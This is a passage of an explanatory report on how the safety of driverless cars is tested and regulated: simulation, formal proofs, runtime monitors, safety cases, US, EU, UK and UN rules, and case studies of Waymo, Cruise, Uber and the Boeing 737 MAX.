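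Replaying a drive works well for sensors, brakes and tyres but badly for other road users, who can't react if the simulated car behaves differently. Engineers therefore compare simulated traffic with real traffic statistically, looking at speeds, gaps between vehicles and the frequency of near misses. A match is more convincing if the data come from a city or season that the builders didn't use to tune the simulator.

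Bloomfield and colleagues add some less obvious requirements. The developer should justify confidence in the software that runs the simulation as well as in the behaviour it models. Tests should be as repeatable as possible, and where they aren't, the developer should explain how that weakens the results. Engineers sometimes have to alter the car's software to run it in a simulator, and they must then show that tests of the altered version still provide evidence about the original.

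### What formal proof adds

A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases too rare for any search to find. The safety model of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, for instance, contains a rule for following another car. Let v be the rear car's speed, u the front car's speed, and r the rear car's response time. While it is responding, the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and after that it brakes at b or harder. The front car never brakes harder than B. The rear car can't run into the front one if the gap is at least:

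vr + ar²/2 + (v + ar)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then about 40 metres. The proof covers every way the front car could slow down within its limit, so no simulation is necessary.

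The proof stops applying as soon as an assumption fails. If worn tyres let the rear car brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 59 metres. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the last term nearly disappears and the rear car needs about 65 metres. The rule gives no protection from a vehicle that the sensors missed. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe formal proofs of safety as dependent on their context rather than absolute, and say that such proofs usually cover only a system's core safety functions.

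The participants in their seminar reported successful experiments with proofs about decision-making and path planning, but thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible. Part of the difficulty is the networks' size, and part is specifying what they should do. An engineer can specify exactly what the small network that stood in for the ACAS X table should do, because its inputs are a few physical quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft. This isn't possible for a network that processes camera images, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian.

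Researchers often prove something weaker, called pointwise robustness. They take one image and prove that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer. Bloomfield and colleagues say that this doesn't support a claim that the system is robust. A proof about one photograph of a pedestrian doesn't cover a photograph of another pedestrian in a different coat. The network's answer may also be wrong, in which case the proof shows that it stays wrong under small changes. Bloomfield and colleagues also suspect that some vision software can never be verified against the properties that matter for safety, although planning software might be.

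### Runtime monitors

If the main software is too complex to verify, engineers can add a simpler program that watches it while the car drives. This runtime monitor might check every planned manoeuvre against the following-distance rule and brake if a manoeuvre would violate it. The monitor can be small enough to prove correct. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend such designs because they reduce the need to trust the machine learning.

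A monitor still has to know what is in front of the car, which seems to bring back the problem of perception. Jackson and colleagues propose a way around part of this problem in *Certified Control*. The main software has to submit evidence with each plan, such as a set of laser readings showing that the lane ahead is clear, and the monitor only checks that evidence. Checking evidence is much easier than finding it, so the monitor can stay simple however complicated the main software becomes.

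How much a monitor helps depends on whether it fails at the same moments as the main software. Suppose the main software plans something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous plan in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in 10 million hours. But suppose both programs use the same camera, and glare on that camera causes 5% of the dangerous plans and also makes the monitor miss them. Then a dangerous plan gets through about once in 200,000 hours, or 50 times as often. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against assuming independence and want developers to measure the correlation where they can.

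The monitor also needs something safe to do when it intervenes. Braking to a halt is usually safe on a quiet street, but it can cause a crash on a motorway.

### Building and attacking a safety case

Tests, proofs and monitors each deal with part of the risk. A safety case is the developer's explanation of why the parts are enough together. Bloomfield and colleagues use a framework called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, and an invented case for a small robotaxi service shows how it works:

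1. The developer states a claim. The car is acceptably safe in one district, by day, on dry roads, below 25 miles an hour. "Acceptably safe" has to mean something definite, such as a maximum rate of crashes that injure someone.
2. An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why they add up to it. The car avoids people at crossings, it stops safely if a part fails, and it notices when rain begins and it has to leave the road.
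3. Each smaller claim gets evidence. For the crossings, the developer offers three million random simulated runs without a collision, which puts the collision probability below one in a million with 95% confidence. Track tests and a comparison of the simulator with recorded driving support the figure.
4. Reviewers attack the case by looking for ways in which all the evidence could be true and the claim false. The real sensor may be noisier than the simulated one, which could make the figure wrong by a factor of 50. Perhaps no simulated pedestrian ever runs, or the software has changed since the tests.

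The developer can answer an objection with new evidence, such as fresh measurements of the sensor. It can also weaken the claim, for example by lowering the speed limit. Or it can leave the objection unresolved and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable.

Without the fourth step, a safety case can turn into a collection of reasons for a decision already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that careful work would have uncovered the hazard.

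A safety case also goes out of date. Bloomfield and colleagues say it should cover whether the car is ready for release and whether it will stay trustworthy as its surroundings and the threats to it change. Tools could help developers track which parts of the argument each software update affects, but Troubitsyna and colleagues report that safety cases have no standard structure and that researchers disagree about what they are. Some treat the argument as a model that a computer can evaluate, while others see it as a way for people to communicate and would keep the calculations separate, as evidence.

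UL 4600, which the standards organisation UL first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, lists many hazards and mistakes that the case has to address, and calls for an independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. Under the standard, the developer classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer addresses known hazards through analysis and targeted tests, and looks for unknown ones through road driving and exploratory simulation. The developer also sets the criterion for when the remaining risk is low enough. Troubitsyna and colleagues call the standard notoriously ambiguous about machine learning.

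A company can therefore follow both standards carefully and still have to decide for itself how safe is safe enough.

### How safe is safe enough?

The most permissive standard in common use is that the car should be safer than the average human driver. Engineers call this a positive risk balance, because the car prevents more harm than it causes. Kalra and Groves (2017) argued for this standard in *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND report. They compared releasing cars that are 10% safer than average drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, and found that early release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, partly because the cars improve with use. The argument depends on the cars improving and on the public not rejecting them because of early deaths.

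It is also very hard to tell whether a car has met this bar. Confirming a 10% lower death rate at 80% statistical power would take about 51 billion miles, according to the formula for road miles.

Others object that the average driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Suppose, using invented figures, that such drivers cover 5% of the miles and cause 40% of the deaths. The remaining drivers would then have a death rate of about 0.69 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for everyone. An autonomous car with a rate of 0.9 would be safer than the average driver, but someone who always drives sober and attentive would increase their risk by switching to it.

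The attentive driver is hard to define as a standard because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for attentive drivers. One solution is a reference driver, a simple model of how a good driver reacts. Suppose the model takes 1.2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 15 metres per second, it stops in 34 metres. The car must therefore stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 40 metres ahead. If it hits one who steps out 25 metres ahead, it still meets the standard, because the model would hit them too. A developer can run this test in simulation, but the result depends on the response time someone chose for the model.

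Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the writing of UL 4600, argues that being safer than human drivers on average isn't enough, because particular people can still face an unreasonable risk when total deaths are low. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region, 20 of them cyclists. Driverless cars replace them and kill 500, 40 of them cyclists. Total deaths have halved, but the risk to cyclists has doubled without their consent.

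A bar for every class of situation protects the cyclists but is even harder to test. If cyclists make up 2% of deaths, showing from mileage alone that their death rate is no higher than before would take 50 times RAND's 275 million miles, or about 14 billion. Someone also has to choose the classes, and if a tester divides driving into 100 of them and applies a 5% significance test to each, a car that is exactly as safe as a human in all of them will look worse in about five. Testers therefore have to rely mainly on scenario tests and argument to show that a car meets this bar, and use the crash record as a later check.

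The United Nations rules of 2026 combine two of these bars. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the car must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The rules don't specify how to measure this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal from May that the manufacturer should explain how it applies the human-driver standard, either with a reference driver or by examining the car's behaviour.

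### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, doesn't approve vehicles before sale, but it investigates defects afterwards and can require a recall. None of the federal standards tests how well software drives. Developers also have to comply with state laws, which vary.

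NHTSA began to change this in 2026. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports a July interview with the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison. NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies" that a driverless car must have, with a test for each, so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Officials want to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Recalls will continue to address individual problems, such as Waymo's cars driving through construction zones at speed.

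The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda still listed the plan at the early "prerule" stage, with an advance notice asking for public comment scheduled for October 2026. The plan calls for tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable.

On 30 July NHTSA also announced ASCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium that will collect data for the new standards. Hunton (2026), a law firm, describes it as the industry's chance to define the standards itself instead of waiting for NHTSA to impose them. Companies have the data and the engineers, so it would be hard to write good tests without them, but the companies will also have to pass those tests. Counting from July 2026, the consortium will finish in mid-2029, so NHTSA will have to write the final rules before then or miss its own target.

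The same announcement granted Zoox, a robotaxi company, the first exemption that lets purpose-built robotaxis operate commercially. Zoox's vehicle doesn't comply with parts of eight federal standards on things like windscreen wipers, rear visibility, brakes and protection in a crash. None of these standards tests the driving software, so the exemption doesn't mean the software has passed a safety test. NHTSA regulates the driving through conditions attached to the exemption, which allow it to issue operational authorisations and expand them as the technology matures. This looks more like supervised, gradual approval than traditional self-certification. Zoox still needs permission from each state, and California requires several permits.

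A national strategy followed on 3 September. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) notes that the strategy creates no binding duties and leaves the division between federal and state powers unchanged. It also confirms that NHTSA is preparing the performance standards. In November, Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) listed a proposal on lamps for automated vehicles, published on 23 October, and a workshop on exemptions and regulation planned for 1 and 2 December. For now, therefore, an American developer decides whether its own software drives well enough, subject to state permits and the threat of a recall.

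### Approval before sale

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. For fully automated vehicles, the authority or a technical service working for it assesses the driving system against a set of specifications. Europalov, a Norwegian database of European law, describes a small-series scheme that exempts these vehicles from some other approval rules if no more than 1,500 of each type are registered per year. A 2026 amendment, published in EUR-Lex, adds separate specifications for automated valet parking, where the technology is ready for large-scale use.

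The cap on the number of cars also limits the harm from any fault the assessment missed, since at most 1,500 new cars of that type can have it each year. But a small fleet gathers evidence slowly. At 50,000 miles a year each, 1,500 cars would need more than three and a half years to drive RAND's 275 million miles.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation in advance. The government has to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for safer roads overall. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and a person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for what the car does while it drives itself. The government says it aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

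### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life. It must show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible, and that the car poses no unreasonable risk. After release, it must monitor and report the car's performance, and the car must record data relevant to safety.

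The rules depend mainly on the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft rules, points out that they contain no numerical performance thresholds. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Authorities can examine the evidence and ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

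Countries adopted the same text under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition, and each decides how much of the text to adopt. China is writing more detailed national rules based on it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), while Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not put it into law.

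UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but that can't be right for the 1958 agreement. The Secretary-General received the draft regulation on 28 July, and countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026), which points to early 2027. The official guidance on interpreting the rules may come later still. Its possible adoption is listed for March 2027 in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the first authorities may have to judge safety cases without it.

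American and UN regulators are thus moving in different directions. Federal law requires American standards to be objective, which suits a fixed test that any laboratory can repeat. Such a test treats every company alike and doesn't depend on how skilled or trusting the assessor is. But developers can tune a car to a published test, and a car that stops for a dummy on a dry track may not stop for a child in fog. A safety case can cover conditions such as fog, and it can change as engineers learn more. However, two competent authorities may disagree about the same case. Where countries recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer could take its car to the most lenient authority, and the others would have to accept the decision. Regulators could also combine the two methods, with fixed tests as a minimum and a safety case for everything the tests leave out.

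### How aircraft certification differs

Aviation regulators approve each airliner design before it enters service, and they require that a failure that could destroy the aircraft happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers don't show this by flying, because by the same calculation as for road miles, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. They instead use redundant parts whose individual failure rates they can measure, and developers trace the most critical software line by line to written requirements. A trained neural network has no lines that correspond to requirements, so developers of driverless cars can't simply use the same method.

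Approval before deployment also depends on who does the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees, and two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

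## What have deployed systems revealed about the tests they passed?

A system's record in service is a check on the decision to release it. For driverless cars in the United States, outsiders mostly have only Waymo's record to study, because no other operator publishes full mileage figures for cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. They have also driven past stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and blocked emergency vehicles, usually without hitting anything, so a crash rate doesn't reveal these failures.

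### How often Waymo's cars crash

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an independent crash count. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies had to report almost any contact, however slight, whereas human drivers fail to report even many serious crashes to the police. To make the company and police reports comparable, the researchers read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it.

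They started with 1,692 records, which came down to 977 incidents without the duplicates. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, along with two that lacked a usable description. Of the remaining 736, they judged 80 reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, or 22% in all. Waymo's cars had 64 of those 159 crashes while driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues compared them with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years. The rates are per million miles:

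| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

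The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix and human drivers drove most of theirs elsewhere, but the reduction is still 67% after weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove, which gives a human rate of 3.84 crashes per million miles.

The city figures are less certain. Austin had two crashes, so the true rate there could be anywhere between about 0.4 and 13 per million miles, a range too wide to be useful. San Francisco's 25 crashes are barely few enough to rule out a rate equal to the human one, and the human figure there also covers Oakland and other places where Waymo did not drive. The Phoenix comparison may favor Waymo, because Arizona's police reports include crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

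The kinds of crash differed too. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle only twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers. They had three crashes with cyclists and one with a pedestrian, too few to compare with human drivers. The uncertainty interval for cyclist crashes runs from 62% fewer than human drivers to 3.7 times as many.

### How firm the comparison is

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which incidents a person would report. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the sample, or 7.4 per million miles. Counting all of them would put Waymo well above the human rate, but it would mean comparing incidents as minor as a scratched bumper with crashes reported to police. The researchers left out 308 of Waymo's incidents, and about 139 of those would have to be wrongly excluded for Waymo's rate to match the human rate. As a check, they looked for signs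 of police involvement and found them in 16% of all the incidents they had judged not reportable. If that share holds for Waymo and every such incident counts, its rate rises to about 2.3 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate.

Road type is harder to adjust for. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. They could not make a similar adjustment for speed limits, because neither side's mileage is available by speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, against 8% of the human crashes, though a quarter of the human records had no speed limit. Waymo may simply have done more of its driving on slow streets.

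Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, but about half of its cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Empty cars lower the injury rate even if they drive no better, because they have no occupants to injure.

The benchmark is the average human driver, not an attentive one. Teoh and colleagues consider this benchmark legitimate but say that beating it doesn't make a car safe. They also warn that the result may not apply to new cities or other companies. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

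### Which severities the miles can settle

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles, they reported 48 Waymo crashes with an injury, 18 in which an airbag deployed and two with a suspected serious injury. They adjusted some human crash rates upwards for unreported crashes, whereas IIHS had filtered Waymo's crashes. The two methods can go wrong in different ways, so their agreement that Waymo crashes less is stronger evidence than either result alone.

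The company's own website has newer figures. Waymo lists about 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026, along with the reductions in serious-injury and airbag crashes, and a summary that Waymo published in August gives the figure for all injury crashes. Each is a percentage and a number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate totals follow:

| Severity | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected at the human rate | Actual |
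|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |

Chance can't explain the results in the first two rows, so any serious doubt about them has to concern the benchmark. The third row, on serious injuries, is based on only about three crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

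It is still largely unsettled whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have included 1.1 fatal crashes on average. It had none, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is about six. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, Waymo's cars could have been in no more than one, whoever was at fault. That mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test without deaths would need, but their calculation assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo repeatedly updated its software over those miles, and one update in August 2025 introduced a fault unrelated to crash rates.

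### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo drove around such a bus. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

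Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an interaction between two parts of the company's software. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The 20 August software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car could drive on to clear the road.

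Waymo knew of 12 citations that resulted from the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The fleet drove roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks between the release's wide rollout and the end of the repair, or 1.5 million miles per citation. Waymo began sending out corrected software on 5 November, after what it called "successful validation", and finished on 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

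The violations continued. The Austin school district had documented 19 when Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the count had reached 23 by late January 2026. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025, so the August release probably can't account for all of them.

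One of the later incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an empty Waymo in Austin that stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

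In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the agency identified came after Waymo finished the repair. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and NHTSA has not reached a conclusion.

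A scenario written beforehand could have caught the original fault, because the law already requires a car to wait when a school bus stops and puts out its arm, until the arm goes back in. The scenario would have to run that long, since the faulty software did stop at first. Road tests in the weeks before the release were less likely to help, since American schools are closed for most of the summer. Catching the January incident would have taken another scenario, in which the remote assistant gives a wrong answer.

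Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company's cars do better than people around school buses, and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). He may be right, but a fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met. Even a favorable comparison wouldn't excuse software that breaks a rule in the same way every time the same conditions recur.

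### A child behind a parked car

A crash outside a school in Santa Monica, California, raises a different problem, because the car may have passed the obvious test of doing better than an attentive human driver. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her, and its model estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If both figures are right, the car had less than a fifth of the energy at impact that it would have had with the human driver.

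But the comparison starts when the child appears, with the human driver already travelling at the car's speed. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, so a careful driver might have slowed down before anyone ran out. The comparison can't test this because its reference driver models only reactions. NHTSA opened an investigation within a week of the crash and is examining, among other things, how the car is meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

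### Freeway construction zones

Waymo later began running its cars without a driver on freeways, which the IIHS comparison had left out. On 11 April 2026, one car drove past a ramp closure sign in Phoenix into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

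Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and gives two causes, which could occur together. The cars failed to recognise a construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. New software improves recognition of construction zones, changes the priorities and slows the car when it may be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the new software by 29 June.

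Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days. A human driver who misreads a closure makes one mistake, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so several can make the same mistake within hours. For the same reason, the 13 incidents are much less informative about the overall rate than 13 independent ones would be.

Engineers could have written the Phoenix scenario in advance without special insight, since a planned closure with a sign at the ramp is an ordinary part of freeway driving. The Bay Area scenario is harder to write in advance because it combines cones with another hazard, arranged so that avoiding the hazard leads through the cones. The system could have passed a test that included only the cones.

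Water caused a similar problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* records that on 20 April an empty Waymo car met a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the car detected that the water might be too deep and slowed down, but did not stop. Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service area while it worked on a repair. The perception software had apparently detected the hazard, so a test of whether the car could detect floodwater would have missed the fault.

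### Blocked streets

In December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). HeadTopics reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed 40 minutes. Waymo suspended the service.

Waymo explained after the blackout that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm. On an ordinary day a few requests arrive and staff answer them quickly. During the blackout, requests came from all over the city at once, so cars waited at junctions and made the congestion worse. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power failures so that they could proceed more decisively.

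A single car tested at a dark traffic light would probably have passed, because the assistant would have answered within seconds. Finding this failure required simulating the whole fleet and its support staff. In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues recommended starting the analysis from the whole transport service, and this blackout closely resembles the hazards such an analysis is meant to find.

Other obstructions involve only one car. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during the response to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such events rarely appear in federal crash data because they involve no collision, and there is no public count from which to calculate their frequency. A delay can still be fatal. A developer could test for such obstructions with a scenario in which an ambulance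 approaches from behind on a street with no room to pull over.

### Uber in Tempe

Two earlier crashes led companies to close driverless programmes. In the first, on the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car was a prototype with a safety driver on board, so the crash is evidence about the safeguards of supervised road testing rather than about a decision to deploy.

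The NTSB's investigation (2019) found that the car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It was then about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles an hour, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed. It therefore kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

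The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Engineers had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard, and by the end of that delay the crash was unavoidable. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software drove. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the encounter with that system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

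The safety driver was then the only remaining safeguard, and she was watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had no adequate means of keeping its drivers attentive. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and inadequate risk assessment as contributing factors.

A scenario with a person crossing the road at night, away from a junction, would have been easy to write and would have exposed both the discarded tracking history and the pause. Uber could also have tested its human safeguard by measuring how often drivers looked away, since the cars already had a camera facing them.

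### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

Cruise said in its recall report to NHTSA (2023), which covered 950 vehicles, that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software then pulled the car out of traffic, which is usually sensible after a minor side impact. The corrected software keeps the car where it is after a crash like this one. Cruise's first reports to the agency omitted the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

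Cruise estimated that, without the repair, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, it would take 30 million to 300 million miles of random driving to have a 95% chance of producing one, which makes the failure too rare for road testing to find.

The faulty decision came after the collision, when a person lay under the stationary car. That can happen in many ways, and a team might never think of this unusual one, in which another driver threw someone in front of the car. But engineers could have started a simulation with the person already underneath and required the car to stay still, whatever had caused the collision.

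Crash counts alone would also have revealed little about the difference between the two companies. In the IIHS data, Cruise and Waymo each had two possibly police-reportable crashes with serious injuries in driverless operation between 2021 and 2024. Cruise did not publish enough mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate its crash rate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was flown by pilots, but one of its automatic systems, MCAS, could push the nose down without their instruction. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed.

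Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement, pull back, and switch off the motor causing it, and it had pilots try this in a simulator. But the NTSB found in a 2019 review that the tests reproduced only the movement, not the sensor fault behind it. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and airspeed and altitude alerts, so the pilots had to work out which of several apparent emergencies to deal with first.

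Indonesia's investigators reached a similar conclusion about the Lion Air crash in their final report (2019). The assumptions about pilots followed industry guidance, but they were wrong, and they made reliance on one sensor look acceptable. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation in four seconds, but a committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) found that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

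The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, helped them find the right switches. Crews and the people around them differ, so one successful simulator session would have been weak evidence that pilots could handle the fault, even if every alarm had sounded.

The tests of the Boeing 737 MAX did not include a scenario in which one angle-of-attack sensor fails just after take-off, with all its consequences, and the crew has to cope without having been told what to expect. When US regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, the revised MCAS, its automated flight-control function, compared two sensors and activated only once per event.

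### Why these failures escaped

Except for the Cruise crash, testers could have found any of these failures without hundreds of millions of miles or clever sampling. Waymo's school bus fault produced a citation every 1.5 million miles. But a simulation could have reproduced the fault for years without reporting it if its specification counted only collisions. More computing time doesn't help when nobody has defined the behavior as a failure.

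In most cases, the harmful action came from a feature meant to prevent some other harm. Waymo's cars moved off to avoid delaying the bus, Uber's car delayed braking in case it was unnecessary, and Cruise's car pulled over to clear the road. Each feature can pass its own tests because the danger appears only when two aims conflict. A car with 300 driving rules has 44,850 pairs of rules, too many for a team to write a scenario for each. Search algorithms could help if engineers rewarded them for finding situations in which two rules require opposite actions.

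The other weak point was the people who were supposed to make up for a fault in the machine, such as the safety driver in Tempe, the remote assistant in Michigan and the airline crews. They were part of the system, but developers are tempted to treat such people as a safeguard that works whenever it's needed. Tests that include them have to simulate realistic human delays and errors, as the ACAS X team did with its pilots' response times. Measuring those delays and errors requires experiments on people who don't know what is about to go wrong.

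The known cases are also the ones that someone could notice. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film any vehicle passing an extended stop arm, so the district could document Waymo's violations individually. Cyclists have no such system, so a car could regularly pass them too closely for years without a citation, a crash report or a recall.

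## How do failures affect public trust?

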